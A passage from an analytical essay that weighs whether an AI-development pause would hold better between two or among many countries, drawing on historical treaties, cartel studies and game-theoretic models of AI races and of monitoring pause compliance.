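Laboratory experiments also leave out many of the hardest parts of a negotiation. Players know exactly what everyone can gain and, in most of these games, learn after each round how much the group has contributed. Nobody can hide tokens or refuse to take part. But players usually can't talk, sign an agreement or offer each other anything in return, all of which governments do routinely. If communication helps medium-sized groups most, as Fonseca and Normann found, then experiments without it probably exaggerate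 the advantage that two governments have over six.

Even pairs, the most cooperative players in the experiment by Nosenzo and colleagues, cut their contributions to 27% in the last round, when nobody could respond to what they did. A government that expected to win the AI race permanently might also cooperate less.

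## Have agreements among few parties held better than agreements among many?

Governments have agreed to limit seal hunting, battleships, nuclear weapons and chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, in groups ranging from two countries to nearly every country. These agreements show how governments behave when a lot is at stake, which laboratory games can't. But nobody assigned the group sizes at random, and the agreements also differed in what each party gave up, what outsiders could gain and how easily anyone could cheat.

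### Seals and battleships

By the 1890s hunters were wiping out the northern fur seal. The seals breed on a few islands in the North Pacific, where the governments that owned the islands could control the killing. Canadian and Japanese crews also shot seals at sea, killing many nursing mothers and losing many of the bodies. In 1893 an arbitration between the United States and Britain, which acted for Canada, produced limits on hunting at sea. The limits didn't bind Japan, and Japanese ships took the seals that Canadians had to leave.

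The four parties to the fur seal convention of 1911 were the United States, Britain, Japan and Russia. The convention banned hunting at sea. To compensate the countries that gave it up, the United States and Russia each gave Canada 15% of the skins from their islands and gave Japan another 15%. Members also closed their markets to skins taken at sea, so outsiders had little reason to start hunting. The main American herd grew from perhaps 200,000 animals to well over a million before Japan withdrew in 1941. An agreement between two parties had not been enough because it left out a country that could take the seals the others gave up.

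In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, five countries limited their capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers). The United States and Britain could each keep 525,000 tons, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. With a few exceptions, none of them could start building a new capital ship for ten years. No outsider could exploit these limits, because the Soviet Union was too poor to build a large fleet and the peace treaty of 1919 had disarmed Germany.

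The limits on capital ships held for over a decade, but the five navies competed in cruisers, because the treaty didn't limit the number of cruisers. At a conference held in London in 1930 to close this gap, only the United States, Britain and Japan accepted the new limits. Japan wanted equality with the other two. It announced in 1934 that it would leave, and was free to build from the end of 1936.

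### The atomic bomb

In June 1946 only the United States had atomic bombs. Its delegate, Bernard Baruch, proposed to the United Nations that an international authority control all dangerous nuclear activity and send inspectors into every country. Under his plan, no government could veto punishment for violations, and the United States would give up its bombs in stages as the system came into force. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and would not surrender its veto. In December ten of the twelve members of the UN's atomic energy commission voted for the plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan was never adopted, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

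Only two governments mattered to the Baruch Plan, and one of them had a monopoly on atomic bombs, so both small numbers and a dominant state favoured it. But the Soviet Union would have had to forgo the bomb while the Americans kept theirs for some years and the knowledge of how to build them permanently. Stalin may have wanted a bomb whatever the terms. Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, repeats the political scientist Harrison Wagner's advice to check for deadlock, in which states have no common interest, before asking why they failed to pursue one. China might see an AI pause that preserved an American lead much as the Soviet Union saw the Baruch Plan.

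The same two countries did reach agreements once both had large arsenals and could keep most of them. Under the SALT I accords of 1972, they froze the number of their long-range missile launchers and limited their missile defences. The accords did not limit warheads, and both countries fitted more of them to each missile. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, they had destroyed 2,692 missiles by 1991. Wolfsthal (2020) writes in *Why Arms Control?* that such pacts arguably prevented a worse arms race. The world's stock of warheads has fallen from about 70,000 in 1986 to about 12,000, although the end of the Cold War explains much of that.

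Third countries mattered even to these two-party deals. *What History Can Teach* (Cameron, 2020) argues that the superpowers also used arms control to contain challenges to their joint dominance. The United States withdrew from the INF Treaty in 2019 mainly because it accused Russia of deploying a banned missile, but American officials also complained that China, which had never joined, was free to build such missiles. New START, the last major treaty, was due to expire in 2021, but the two governments extended it by five years (CSBA, *Future of Arms Control In Its Past*). Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, was already writing of the collapse of the Cold War arms control regime.

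The years a treaty stays in force may overstate how long its members comply. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), a think tank critical of arms control, argues that Washington tends to tolerate breaches to protect the negotiations. This is a fair warning, but in the 1980s Washington publicly accused the Soviet Union of building a banned radar at Krasnoyarsk, and Moscow eventually admitted the breach and agreed to dismantle it.

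### Many members, few producers

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) has about 190 members. Five of them may keep nuclear weapons, and the rest have promised not to acquire any. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Today nine do. The four besides the permitted five are India, Pakistan and Israel, which never joined the treaty, and North Korea, which announced its withdrawal in 2003. The treaty may not be the reason the number stayed low, since Kennedy may have been too pessimistic and most members had no weapons programme to give up.

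A few states have done much of the work of enforcing the NPT. The United States and the Soviet Union both pressed their allies not to build nuclear weapons. After India's first test in 1974, the handful of countries that exported nuclear technology began to coordinate their controls. Even so, Iraq ran a secret nuclear weapons programme while it was a member of the treaty, and inspectors uncovered it only after the Gulf War of 1991.

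The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which restricts chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, now has 198 parties and has cut the use of those chemicals by about 99%. Production was concentrated, and the American company DuPont made about a quarter of the world's chlorofluorocarbons. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the protocol would cost the country about $21 billion and bring it about $3.6 trillion in benefits, mostly by preventing skin cancer. If the United States made the cuts alone, it would still gain about $1.4 trillion. By these estimates the group was privileged in Olson's sense, since one member would gain by acting alone.

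The protocol's rules also gave other countries a reason to join. Members stopped trading CFCs with non-members, and rich members paid into a fund that helped poorer ones switch to other chemicals. The treaty could not take effect until eleven countries accounting for two-thirds of world consumption had ratified it. A similar rule for a pause, based on shares of compute, would prevent two countries without large data centres from bringing the agreement into force, as Miotti's draft allows.

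| Agreement | Parties | Dominant party | What outsiders could gain | How members checked | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fur seals, 1911 | 4 | None | Little, because members refused skins taken at sea | Patrols and control of the skin trade | Held for 30 years |
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | 5 | None; two equal leaders | Little, because none could build a large fleet soon | Spies and newspapers | Limited capital ships until 1936 |
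| Baruch Plan, 1946 | 12 negotiators, 2 of them decisive | United States | A bomb | Inspectors with wide access | Never adopted |
| US–Soviet treaties, from 1972 | 2 | None | Little at first, more as China armed | Satellites, later inspectors as well | Deep cuts, but most of the treaties have ended |
| NPT, 1968 | About 190 | United States and Soviet Union | A bomb | International inspectors | Nine nuclear states |
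| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | 198 | United States, the largest producer | Little, because of trade bans | Official reports and air samples | Use down by about 99% |

The number of parties does not predict the outcome in these cases. The agreements that held generally included the countries able to undo them, or left outsiders with little to gain. But the restraint that mattered always came from a limited number of countries, so the large treaties do not show that fifty states could keep a pause that any one of them could ruin.

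### Why Oye expected larger groups to fail

Oye gave several reasons why cooperation among states becomes harder as their number grows. One is that it takes more effort to find terms that suit everyone. In the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, two governments had to understand each other, whereas in 1914 many governments had to identify one another's interests and intentions in a few weeks. But the two crises also differed in many other ways. In 1962, for example, both leaders knew that a war could destroy their countries within hours.

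A larger group is also more likely to contain a government that cares little about the future, can't control its own officials or can't tell whether others are cheating. In a larger group, it is harder to punish a cheat without hurting anyone else. If two states have paused and one resumes training because the other cheated, only the cheat suffers. In a group of twenty, resuming would also endanger the eighteen other states that had kept their word, and some of them might then resume as well.

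Institutions can make punishment more selective. Oye's example is CoCom, a committee through which Western governments and Japan controlled exports to the Soviet Union. Its members agreed on a list of banned goods, so they did not have to treat every doubtful sale as a betrayal. A pause would need a similar definition of a breach and a penalty that falls only on the offender, such as withholding chips.

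Governments can instead shrink the group, but Oye warned that this usually reduces the gains and may harm outsiders, who then have reason to undermine the deal. Shrinking the group is also not always possible. Two countries can open their markets to each other without involving anyone else, but an embargo on a critical technology fails if one supplier keeps selling. A pause is closer to the embargo if a state outside the agreement could train a dangerous system.

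In *Achieving Cooperation under Anarchy*, the concluding essay of the same collection, Axelrod and Keohane (1985) treated the number of players as one of three main influences on cooperation, along with how far states' interests coincide and how much they expect to deal with each other again. They added that perceptions and the links between issues also matter.

### Why two rivals often fail

Small numbers are not enough to secure an agreement. Pairs of rivals rarely limit their weapons, although an arms race costs both sides a great deal. Fear of secret cheating only partly explains this, because a state could prove its compliance by letting inspectors go anywhere. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that such inspectors would also learn things that would help an enemy win a war. An agreement therefore has to reveal enough about each state to expose cheating, but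 not so much that its rival would rather exploit the information than keep the deal.

Suppose a state would gain 30 by cheating undetected and lose 10 if its rival caught it. It will comply only if the chance of detection is at least 75%. If satellites alone provide that, the two sides need no inspectors. If satellites provide only 40%, inspections must raise the chance to 75%. But if any inspections that raised it above 70% would reveal enough to make an attack attractive, no level of inspection will work. If the gain from cheating fell to 20, the state would comply at 67%, and inspections that gave a chance of between 67% and 70% would satisfy both sides. The numbers are invented and the example is much simpler than Coe and Vaynman's model, but it shows how two states can fail to agree even when both would be better off with a deal.

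The naval treaties fit this account well. Battleships took years to build, usually in plain view, and the British Admiralty expected to learn of any new one without inspections. Many of the same governments also discussed limits on armies and air forces but agreed on none. Aircraft factories could switch quickly from civilian to military planes, so the limits would have needed inspections. Inspections had worked in defeated Germany, but Britain refused them for itself. It feared they would show how far its stocks of war material had fallen, and so how little its promise to defend France was worth. About as many governments took part in the talks that failed as in those that succeeded, so this is some of the best evidence that numbers alone did not decide the outcome.

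Coe and Vaynman found the same pattern in the Cold War. Talks on freezing missile numbers failed in 1964, but the similar SALT I talks succeeded after satellites had improved. In the INF talks, the United States first proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", then realised that it did not want Soviet inspectors in its own factories. Later it proposed inspecting a single missile plant, with a sensor that could recognise a banned missile without revealing the design of the others. By then, Soviet leaders had decided that inspections would embarrass their military more than weaken it. Mikhail Gorbachev, who wanted better relations, had also come to power between the two rounds of INF talks, so the new inspection plan was not the only reason they succeeded.

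Governments can also misread another state's secrecy. Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. Coe and Vaynman argue that Saddam Hussein feared the inspectors would help the United States overthrow him, since some of the sites they wanted to see were his palaces and his security service's offices. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of guilt, which contributed to the war of 2003. A Chinese refusal to open military data centres under a pause would be similarly ambiguous.

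Coe and Vaynman did not choose these cases at random, so the cases can't show how often secrecy is the main obstacle. But the three settings they studied account for almost 40% of all military spending over the past two centuries. Their argument also implies that partial limits are easier to police than total bans, because a few hidden weapons matter less between states that each have a hundred than between states that have none. For the same reason, an AI slowdown might need less strict inspections than a halt, which would partly offset the difficulty of checking a limit that keeps changing.

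### Do demanding treaties attract fewer members?

A pause that required little might attract nearly every country and achieve nothing. Many scholars expect that, generally, the more a treaty demands, the fewer countries will join. Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2013) tested this in *Is there a “Depth versus Participation” dilemma in international cooperation?* by counting how many countries had ratified each of 211 global environmental treaties and protocols by 2006. The table shows how the number of ratifications changed with each treaty feature when the others stayed the same.

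| Feature of the treaty | Change in ratifications |
|---|---|
| Specific numerical targets | −30% |
| A secretariat of its own | −34% |
| Monitoring | +6% (not significant) |
| Enforcement | +6% (not significant) |
| A procedure for settling disputes | +29% |
| Aid for any member | +79% |
| Aid for developing countries | +648% |

Fewer countries ratified treaties that had numerical targets or their own secretariat. The secretariat result may arise because more ambitious treaties tend to create one. Monitoring and enforcement provisions had no clear effect on ratification. For the Montreal Protocol, which combined targets, monitoring and enforcement with aid, the model predicted 145 ratifications, compared with 164 in the data. But Bernauer and colleagues recorded only whether a treaty had enforcement provisions, not whether these were effective. They admit that countries may not mind provisions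 they expect to be nominal. Ratification also doesn't show that a country changed its behaviour. Aid might bring many poorer countries into a pause, but it would do little to persuade the United States or China.

Bearce, Chernoff and Eldredge (2021), in *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?*, estimated how much more two countries traded if both belonged to the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) or to its successor, the World Trade Organization (WTO). GATT began in 1948 with about two dozen members, and the WTO began in 1995 with around a hundred. In both organisations the effect was largest when membership was smallest, and as membership grew it eventually became too small to distinguish from zero.

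They blame consensus decision-making, which gives every member a veto. Timing may explain part of the decline, since tariffs were very high after the war and the easiest cuts came first. The most damaging recent veto came from the largest member, the United States, which blocked the appointment of judges to the WTO's appeals body until, in December 2019, only one remained of the three it needs to hear a case. The two-member Executive Council in the MIRI draft has the same weakness, because either member can block a decision.

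### How long cartels last

Cartels provide many more cases than treaties do. *What Determines Cartel Success?* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2006) reviewed dozens of studies and found that cartels last about five years on average, though many collapse within a year and some survive for decades. Economists generally expect cartels with fewer firms to last longer, but the results were mixed. In Richard Posner's study of American cases, 52% of the 79 cartels with ten or fewer firms lasted at least six years, compared with 64% of the 28 larger ones. With so small a sample, this gap could easily be due to chance, but it doesn't support the idea that small cartels last longer.

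A cartel's market share is a better guide to how long it will last than its number of members. Three studies found that cartels with a larger share lasted longer, which fits Olson's reasoning about exclusive goods. Levenstein and Suslow also found that new competitors and failed bargaining broke up more cartels than secret cheating did. Rapid growth and unexpected changes in demand also made cartels less stable. These findings are discouraging for a pause, because AI is growing fast, new states could enter, and the parties would often have to renegotiate the limit.

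Large cartels usually have help from a third party, such as a trade association. According to Connor (2011), cartels with such help had 15.5 firms on average, while those with no known support had 4.7. An association can collect figures from each firm so that members don't have to monitor each other directly. An international inspectorate could do the same for states. If it reported only whether a state was complying, it would also ease the problem Coe and Vaynman describe, though both sides would have to trust it with their secrets.

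How a cartel handles change seems to matter more than how harshly it punishes cheating. Levenstein and Suslow (2011) found in *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do* that international cartels were less likely to break up if they had planned how to handle changes in demand. Cartels that retaliated against suspected cheats were more likely to collapse. Retaliation may have caused some of these collapses, but cartels already in trouble also have more cheating to punish.

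These studies share a serious weakness because many of their cartels are ones that prosecutors caught. A conspiracy of thirty firms leaves more witnesses than a conspiracy of three, and two or three firms may be able to keep prices high without ever meeting. The most successful small groups could therefore be missing from the data. A cartel can also increase the number of firms in an industry, because high prices keep weak firms in business. A long-lived cartel might then have many members because it succeeded.

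### Treaties that nobody tried

The history of treaties has the same problem. Governments rarely spend years negotiating an agreement they expect to fail, so the hardest cases mostly go unrecorded. Suppose half of international problems are easy and half are hard, and that two-party agreements hold on 90% of the easy problems and 50% of the hard ones, while ten-party agreements hold on 80% and 10%. If governments try two-party agreements on everything but ten-party agreements only on easy problems, 70% of the two-party agreements will hold, compared with 80% of the ten-party ones. Ten-party agreements will look more reliable even though they are less reliable on both kinds of problem.

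The bias could also be in the opposite direction. Two rivals often negotiate because they are dangerous to each other, while a treaty among many countries may cover something that few of them care about. The breakdown of US–Soviet arms control and the survival of a minor environmental treaty would then have more to do with the stakes than with the number of members.

Governments also choose the members to suit the problem. The fur seal convention of 1911 had four parties because four countries mattered to the seal trade. Nine governments attended the Washington conference, but only the five with large navies signed the limits on capital ships. We can't tell from these treaties what would have happened with more members or fewer. The seal agreement of 1893 offers a useful comparison because it dealt with the same problem as the 1911 convention with two fewer parties, and it failed. But the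 1911 convention also added payments and a trade ban, so membership wasn't the only change.

### How AI compute differs

A large data centre is as hard to hide as a battleship under construction. It needs a big site, a great deal of electricity and thousands of imported chips. It is much harder to see what the chips are doing, because the same chips can train a new model or answer customers' questions. A limit on building data centres would therefore be easier to check from outside than a limit on training.

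The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which had no inspectors, may be a closer precedent for a training limit. The Soviet Union joined and then secretly expanded its weapons programme, partly in institutes that claimed to do civilian research. Outsiders could not easily tell legitimate laboratories from illegal ones. Limiting the convention to two parties would not have solved that problem, and a pause between the United States and China would face it too.

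Private ownership may make inspections easier to accept, since a commercial data centre should contain fewer military secrets than an army base. But inspectors might still see government work or learn how a company trains its models. A device that reported whether chips were training a large model, without revealing anything about the model, would serve the same purpose as the INF sensor did for missiles. Al Ramiah and colleagues' warning about chips with built-in limits suggests that such hardware is unlikely to be available soon.

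Air samples can reveal violations of the Montreal Protocol. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, a banned chemical, had risen, and they traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell again soon afterwards. A forbidden AI training run couldn't be detected this way. There would also be less time to respond than navies had, because a battleship took years to build and a training run can take months.

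Parties to the older agreements could often replace what they gave up. Chemical companies sold substitutes for CFCs, and the sealing nations shared skins from a growing herd. AI companies could keep selling their existing models during a pause but would have no substitute for better ones. The sealing nations could also count the animals each year and see that restraint was working. Governments that paused AI training could not count the disasters they had avoided, so one that had doubted the danger from the start would have little new reason to stay in the agreement.

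## What do models of an AI race say about the number of racers?

Researchers can change the number of racers in a mathematical model and hold everything else constant, which they can't do with the record of past treaties, but the results depend on the model's assumptions. Most models of an AI race have only two racers. The few that allow more give conflicting results on whether extra racers add to the danger.

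### Skill, safety and enmity

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in a journal in 2016) models *n* teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a skill level, equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus safety wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

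A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team's AI works, where *e* is enmity. When *e* is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and when *e* is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. When *µ* is large, teams differ so much in skill that skipping precautions rarely changes who wins.

Suppose *µ* is 1, *e* is 0.5, and no team knows anyone's skill, including its own. A team that lowers its safety by 0.01 raises its chance of winning by 0.01, however many rivals it has. But it also makes a disaster 0.01 more likely in the cases where it would have won anyway. With two teams, each wins half the time, so at full safety the gain and the loss are both 0.005, and neither team lowers its safety. With six teams, each wins only a sixth of the time, so the loss falls to 0.0017 while the gain is still 0.005, and all six lower their safety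 until *s* is one-third.

In general, *s* is *µ*/(*en*), up to a maximum of 1. Because enmity (*e*) and the number of teams (*n*) appear only as a product, two teams with full enmity (*e* = 1) are as dangerous as four teams with half that enmity.

The table applies the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues to two and six teams, with *e* at 0.5.

| Whose skill each team knows | 2 teams, *µ* = 1 | 6 teams, *µ* = 1 | 2 teams, *µ* = 5 | 6 teams, *µ* = 5 |
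|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's | 0% | 67% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own | 56% | 76% | 3.0% | 1.7% |
| Everybody's | 42% | 72% | 9.7% | 25% |

More teams usually mean a higher risk of disaster, except when each team knows only its own skill and skill matters a great deal. A skilled team then expects to win without cutting corners, so only unskilled teams take large risks, and the best of six teams is rarely unskilled. With these numbers, six teams are safer than two when *µ* is above about 4.3.

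When every team knows everybody's skill, only the gap between the best two matters. The leader takes as many precautions as it can without letting the second team overtake it, so its safety level is the gap divided by *e*. If it leads by 0.2, its safety level is 0.4 and the risk of disaster is 60%, whether there are two teams or sixty. The last row of the table shows a higher risk for six teams only because the best two of six tend to be closer together. The average gap is *µ*/7 with six teams and *µ*/3 with two.

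### When extra racers make a race safer

In this model, only the winner can cause a disaster, so a team that cuts its precautions bears the extra risk only if it wins. Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, made a different assumption and found that a race is most dangerous when it has two racers.

In Polborn's model, each player decides how far to loosen the restrictions on a technology. If the player with the loosest restrictions passes an unknown limit, a catastrophe strikes everyone. Otherwise the players compete for a prize, and looser restrictions improve a player's chance of winning it. The parameter *α* measures how much a small advantage improves that chance. All players end up with equally loose restrictions, because a stricter player would fall behind without making anyone safer.

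Adding players reduces the reward for recklessness, since a small advantage is less likely to beat many rivals than one. It hardly changes the expected loss, because a catastrophe is just as bad for a player however many others it kills. The table shows the lowest risk of catastrophe at which no player would gain by loosening restrictions further, if the prize is worth a tenth of what a player would lose in a catastrophe.

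| Players | Risk if *α* = 3 | Risk if *α* = 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.7% | 42% |
| 3 | 6.1% | 40% |
| 6 | 4.3% | 37% |
| 10 | 3.4% | 34% |

Polborn's own formula gives a steeper fall, to 29% for six players when *α* is 30. But the formula covers only very small changes, and at 29% a player would gain by loosening its restrictions by about 7%. The table also covers larger changes, and in it extra players still help, but less than Polborn's formula implies.

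These figures also describe the best case. Complete recklessness is always a stable outcome as well, since no player gains by being careful when another is not. The player who most wants to win sets the level of risk for everyone. If one of the six players valued the prize three times as highly as in the table, the risk at *α* = 3 would rise from 4.3% to 11%, which is higher than the risk with two moderate players.

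Polborn later co-wrote a model with the opposite result. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) studied firms that divide resources between speed and safety as they race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match people at a wide range of mental work. When more firms share a fixed pool of resources, they spend more of it on speed, and the risk rises. Beyond a certain number of firms, they keep racing even though each firm expects AGI to do that firm more harm than good. Dziuda explained in a UChicago Harris article (2026) that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it took part, so it might as well try to win.

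A fixed pool is a reasonable assumption for companies that compete for the same engineers and chips. It is less reasonable for governments, because a third country that enters the race can bring its own money and scientists. But the new country would still compete for advanced chips as long as few factories can make them.

In the same model, according to UChicago Harris, giving firms more resources can make the race safer when there are few firms, because they spend some of the extra on safety. A compute cap on two countries could therefore make the race less safe if it also left them with less compute for safety research. A cap only on large training runs would avoid much of this problem.

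### Two states that can race or pause

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models a choice closer to the one governments would face, in which two states each decide whether to race towards superintelligence or pause. The paper is a preprint from May and has not been peer reviewed. Two of its authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on developing superintelligence.

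A state gets 1 for winning safely. If its rival wins safely, it gets 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage, so it gets nothing when *W* is 1. If anyone loses control of a superintelligent system, both states lose *C*. When both states make the same choice, the leader's chance of winning is 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/*σ*)), where Δ is the capability gap between them and *σ* is the uncertainty about what it would take to build superintelligence. This chance is 50% for equal states and rises with the gap.

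In Roussel and colleagues' model, a state that races gains speed but has a 15% chance of losing control if it wins. The 15% is their judgement, based on surveys in which 38–51% of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome.

If two equal states both pause, with *W* at 1 and *σ* at 0.2, each has an even chance of winning, worth 0.5. A state that races alone raises its chance of winning to 68%, which is worth 0.68 × (0.85 − 0.15*C*). If *C* is above 0.76, that is less than 0.5, so a state that expects its rival to pause will pause too. A state that expects its rival to race will pause only if *C* is above about 2.2. The table shows the results for unequal states with the same *W* and *σ*.

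| Cost of losing control (*C*) | Equal states | Small gap (leader has a 62% chance) | Large gap (leader has an 88% chance) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Both race | Both race | Only the laggard races |
| 1 | Each pauses if the other does | Both race | Only the laggard races |
| 1.5 | Each pauses if the other does | Both pause | Only the laggard races |
| 2.5 | Both pause | Both pause | Both pause |

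Roussel and colleagues named the four outcomes. Both states race in "Preemption" and both pause in "Safe Harmony". In "Trust", the trust game described earlier, each state wants to pause only if the other does. In "Subversion", the leader pauses and the laggard tries to overtake it.

In the model, racing is most likely when the states are nearly level, because cutting corners is then most likely to change who wins. If two states are level and only one races, its chance of winning rises by 18 percentage points. A leader with an 88% chance of winning would gain only 6 points by racing alone, so it gives up little by pausing.

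But the table also shows that a larger gap doesn't make a joint pause easier. A laggard with a 12% chance of winning can raise it to 22% by racing alone. Since it would still usually lose, its racing adds only about three percentage points to the risk of disaster. When *C* is 1.5, equal states can pause together if they trust each other, but a distant laggard races whatever the leader does.

A two-player model cannot show whether the number of players matters. Roussel and colleagues expect that more players would leave less room for a pause, but they base this on the earlier result of Armstrong and colleagues. Polborn's model gives a reason to doubt that expectation.

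The "pause" in this model is also milder than an agreement to stop. A state that pauses takes every precaution, but one of the two states still eventually builds superintelligence, and the leader is still more likely to build it first. A leader should find that easier to accept than a halt that lets its rival catch up.

Roussel and colleagues also argue that governments now fear losing control more than they used to, citing open letters, opinion polls and the safety institutes that several countries set up in 2023 and 2024. Those sources are weak evidence about the American government of November 2026, whose president opposed any global control of AI.

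### Does a shared danger stop a race?

Other researchers disagree about whether fear of a catastrophe should make a state pause. Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, whose work Roussel and colleagues describe, think the race is a trust game rather than a prisoner's dilemma, because racing makes both a war between great powers and a loss of control more likely. Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum add in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that when one country races, its opponents become more likely to race too, so racing brings less of an advantage than its supporters expect. Dung also co-wrote the preprint by Roussel and colleagues, so the two papers are not fully independent.

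*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a gloomier conclusion. If a catastrophe would be just as bad for a state whoever caused it, the harm cancels out when the state decides whether to move first. The paper predicts the same result for more than two racers but doesn't work out that case. The harm cancels out completely only if the rival would run the same risk anyway. If the rival would stop once the first state stopped, racing adds to the danger, and the harm becomes a reason not to race.

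Whether a rival would stop depends partly on whether it can see and respond to what the first state does. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time while safety research advances at a steady rate. The risk of disaster starts when the most capable system gets ahead of safety research, and it grows as the gap widens. The firms race when the risk is low, but when it is high they keep to the speed of safety research ("pacing"). In between, either outcome is stable, and which one occurs depends on what each firm expects the other to do. Fudenberg and Koh think the results may also apply to the United States and China.

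In a simple version, suppose that both firms' profits grow by 10% a year if they race and by 5% if they pace. If racing carries a risk of disaster above 5% a year, pacing together is worth more to both firms than racing together. Each firm is still tempted to pull ahead, but the threat that its rival would start racing again gives it a reason not to.

Secrecy weakens that threat, because a firm that can hide its progress for some time can build a larger lead before its rival responds. Armstrong and colleagues found instead that teams take the fewest risks when they know nothing about anyone's skill, but the teams in their model choose once and can't react to each other. A pause lasts only if its members can react, so the argument for openness is stronger for a pause.

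### Laggards

Even when Fudenberg and Koh's firms pace each other, a firm that is behind races until it catches up, and the firms slow down together only once they are level. This again suggests that a pause between a clear leader and a laggard would need an extra incentive to keep the laggard in, such as payments or access to the leader's models.

Other work on laggards is less developed. According to Fudenberg and Koh, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) studied a race in which waiting gives the racers time to learn more about a risky technology. A leader can usually wait longer than a laggard. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that players in a simple race game chose unsafe development more often when they were behind.

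*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) extends a game of this kind from two companies to larger groups. In each round, a company can advance 1 step safely or 1.5 steps unsafely. Each unsafe step raises the company's chance of a setback if it wins. The players don't know how many rounds the race will last, and the company in front at the end takes the prize. But the players were language models, which behaved more extremely than people do, so their choices are a poor guide to what six governments would do.

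### Why growing compute shortens a pause

A pause freezes what each country's AI can do, but companies may keep installing chips. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026), a working paper, shows that this buildup makes cheating quicker the longer the pause lasts.

In Gan's model, the follower advances by doing its own research and by copying the leader. Suppose it is 60 points behind and gains 10 points a month, 8 by copying and 2 by research. At that rate it would catch up with a leader that stopped in six months. But copying slows as the gap closes, because there is less left to copy, so the follower needs about twelve months. Gan took the six-month lag and the twelve-month catch-up time from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and inferred that copying supplies about four-fifths of the follower's progress. Twelve months is about twice as long as Scher and colleagues expected a pause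 by the United States alone to last.

If both countries pause, the gap between them stays the same. But Gan assumed that their compute doubles every six months, and that this doubles the speed of research every year. A follower therefore catches up faster the later it cheats. It needs 12 months if it cheats at the start of the pause, 8.6 months if it waits a year, and 5.7 months if it waits two years.

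The leader therefore has less and less time to catch a cheat. In Gan's example, each country gets a payoff of 2.5 if both keep the pause and 1 if both race. A country that cheats gets 3.2 if it catches up before anyone finds out, and 1 if inspectors expose it in time. A country gains nothing by cheating if the chance of exposure in time is at least 32%. As the time available shrinks, inspectors have to work faster to maintain that chance, which costs more. Neither country will pay more than the 1.5 it gains from the pause, and the cost passes that level after 18.9 months.

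A 32% chance of exposure removes the incentive to cheat, but a country that cheated anyway would go undetected 68% of the time. If a single breach could be catastrophic, governments might want to cut that chance to 10%. This would take about six times as much monitoring, which even at the start of the pause would cost about three and a half times what either country would pay.

The time runs out sooner when the two countries are more alike. Some of Gan's results are in the table.

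| The two countries | Months a cheat needs at the start | Months it needs after two years | Last month the pause holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follower six months behind, 81% of its progress from copying | 12.0 | 5.7 | 18.9 |
| Follower six months behind, 41% from copying | 7.6 | 2.6 | 2.5 |
| Follower six months behind, with as much compute as the leader and no copying | 4.4 | 1.2 | Never holds |
| Equals, where a 12-month lead is decisive | 12.0 | 3.9 | 12.4 |
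| Equals, where a 6-month lead is decisive | 6.0 | 1.7 | Never holds |

A follower that does its own research doesn't slow down as it approaches the leader, and it benefits from every new chip. If the countries are equal, any secret progress immediately puts the country that cheats ahead, so the effect of cheating depends on how large a lead would be decisive. Cheaper monitoring can partly offset these problems. If monitoring cost half as much, a pause could start even if the follower had as much compute as the leader.

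None of these dates is a forecast. Gan chose the payoffs and the monitoring cost for illustration, and no evidence shows how much a government would value control over AI. The leader's time to respond to cheating comes from a model of the follower's progress, but the follower's time to respond is an assumed twelve months. The example also treats a temporary lead as decisive, but in Gan's simulation, a leader that did not respond to the cheating until the three-year pause ended would still reach the most advanced stage of AI first.

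The finding that cheating gets quicker as compute grows is more reliable than the dates, but it depends on compute continuing to grow. If compute doubled every three months, the agreement in Gan's example would last 10.9 months instead of 18.9. If compute stopped growing, cheating would take as long in the second year as in the first. This supports limiting chip production as well as training during a pause, as Al Ramiah and colleagues proposed. Gan found that joint safety research would also help. If both countries did as much safety research as the leader, the agreement would last until month 25.5.

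Fear of a catastrophe can weaken a pause as well as motivate it. In Gan's simulation, the risk of catastrophe from an unrestrained race was 80%, so high that a leader that caught its rival cheating would rather keep waiting than start a race. Its threat to race is therefore not credible. The threat becomes credible only after about six months of safety research have made a race less dangerous, and the pause then holds only until month 10.4.

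### Number, closeness and belief

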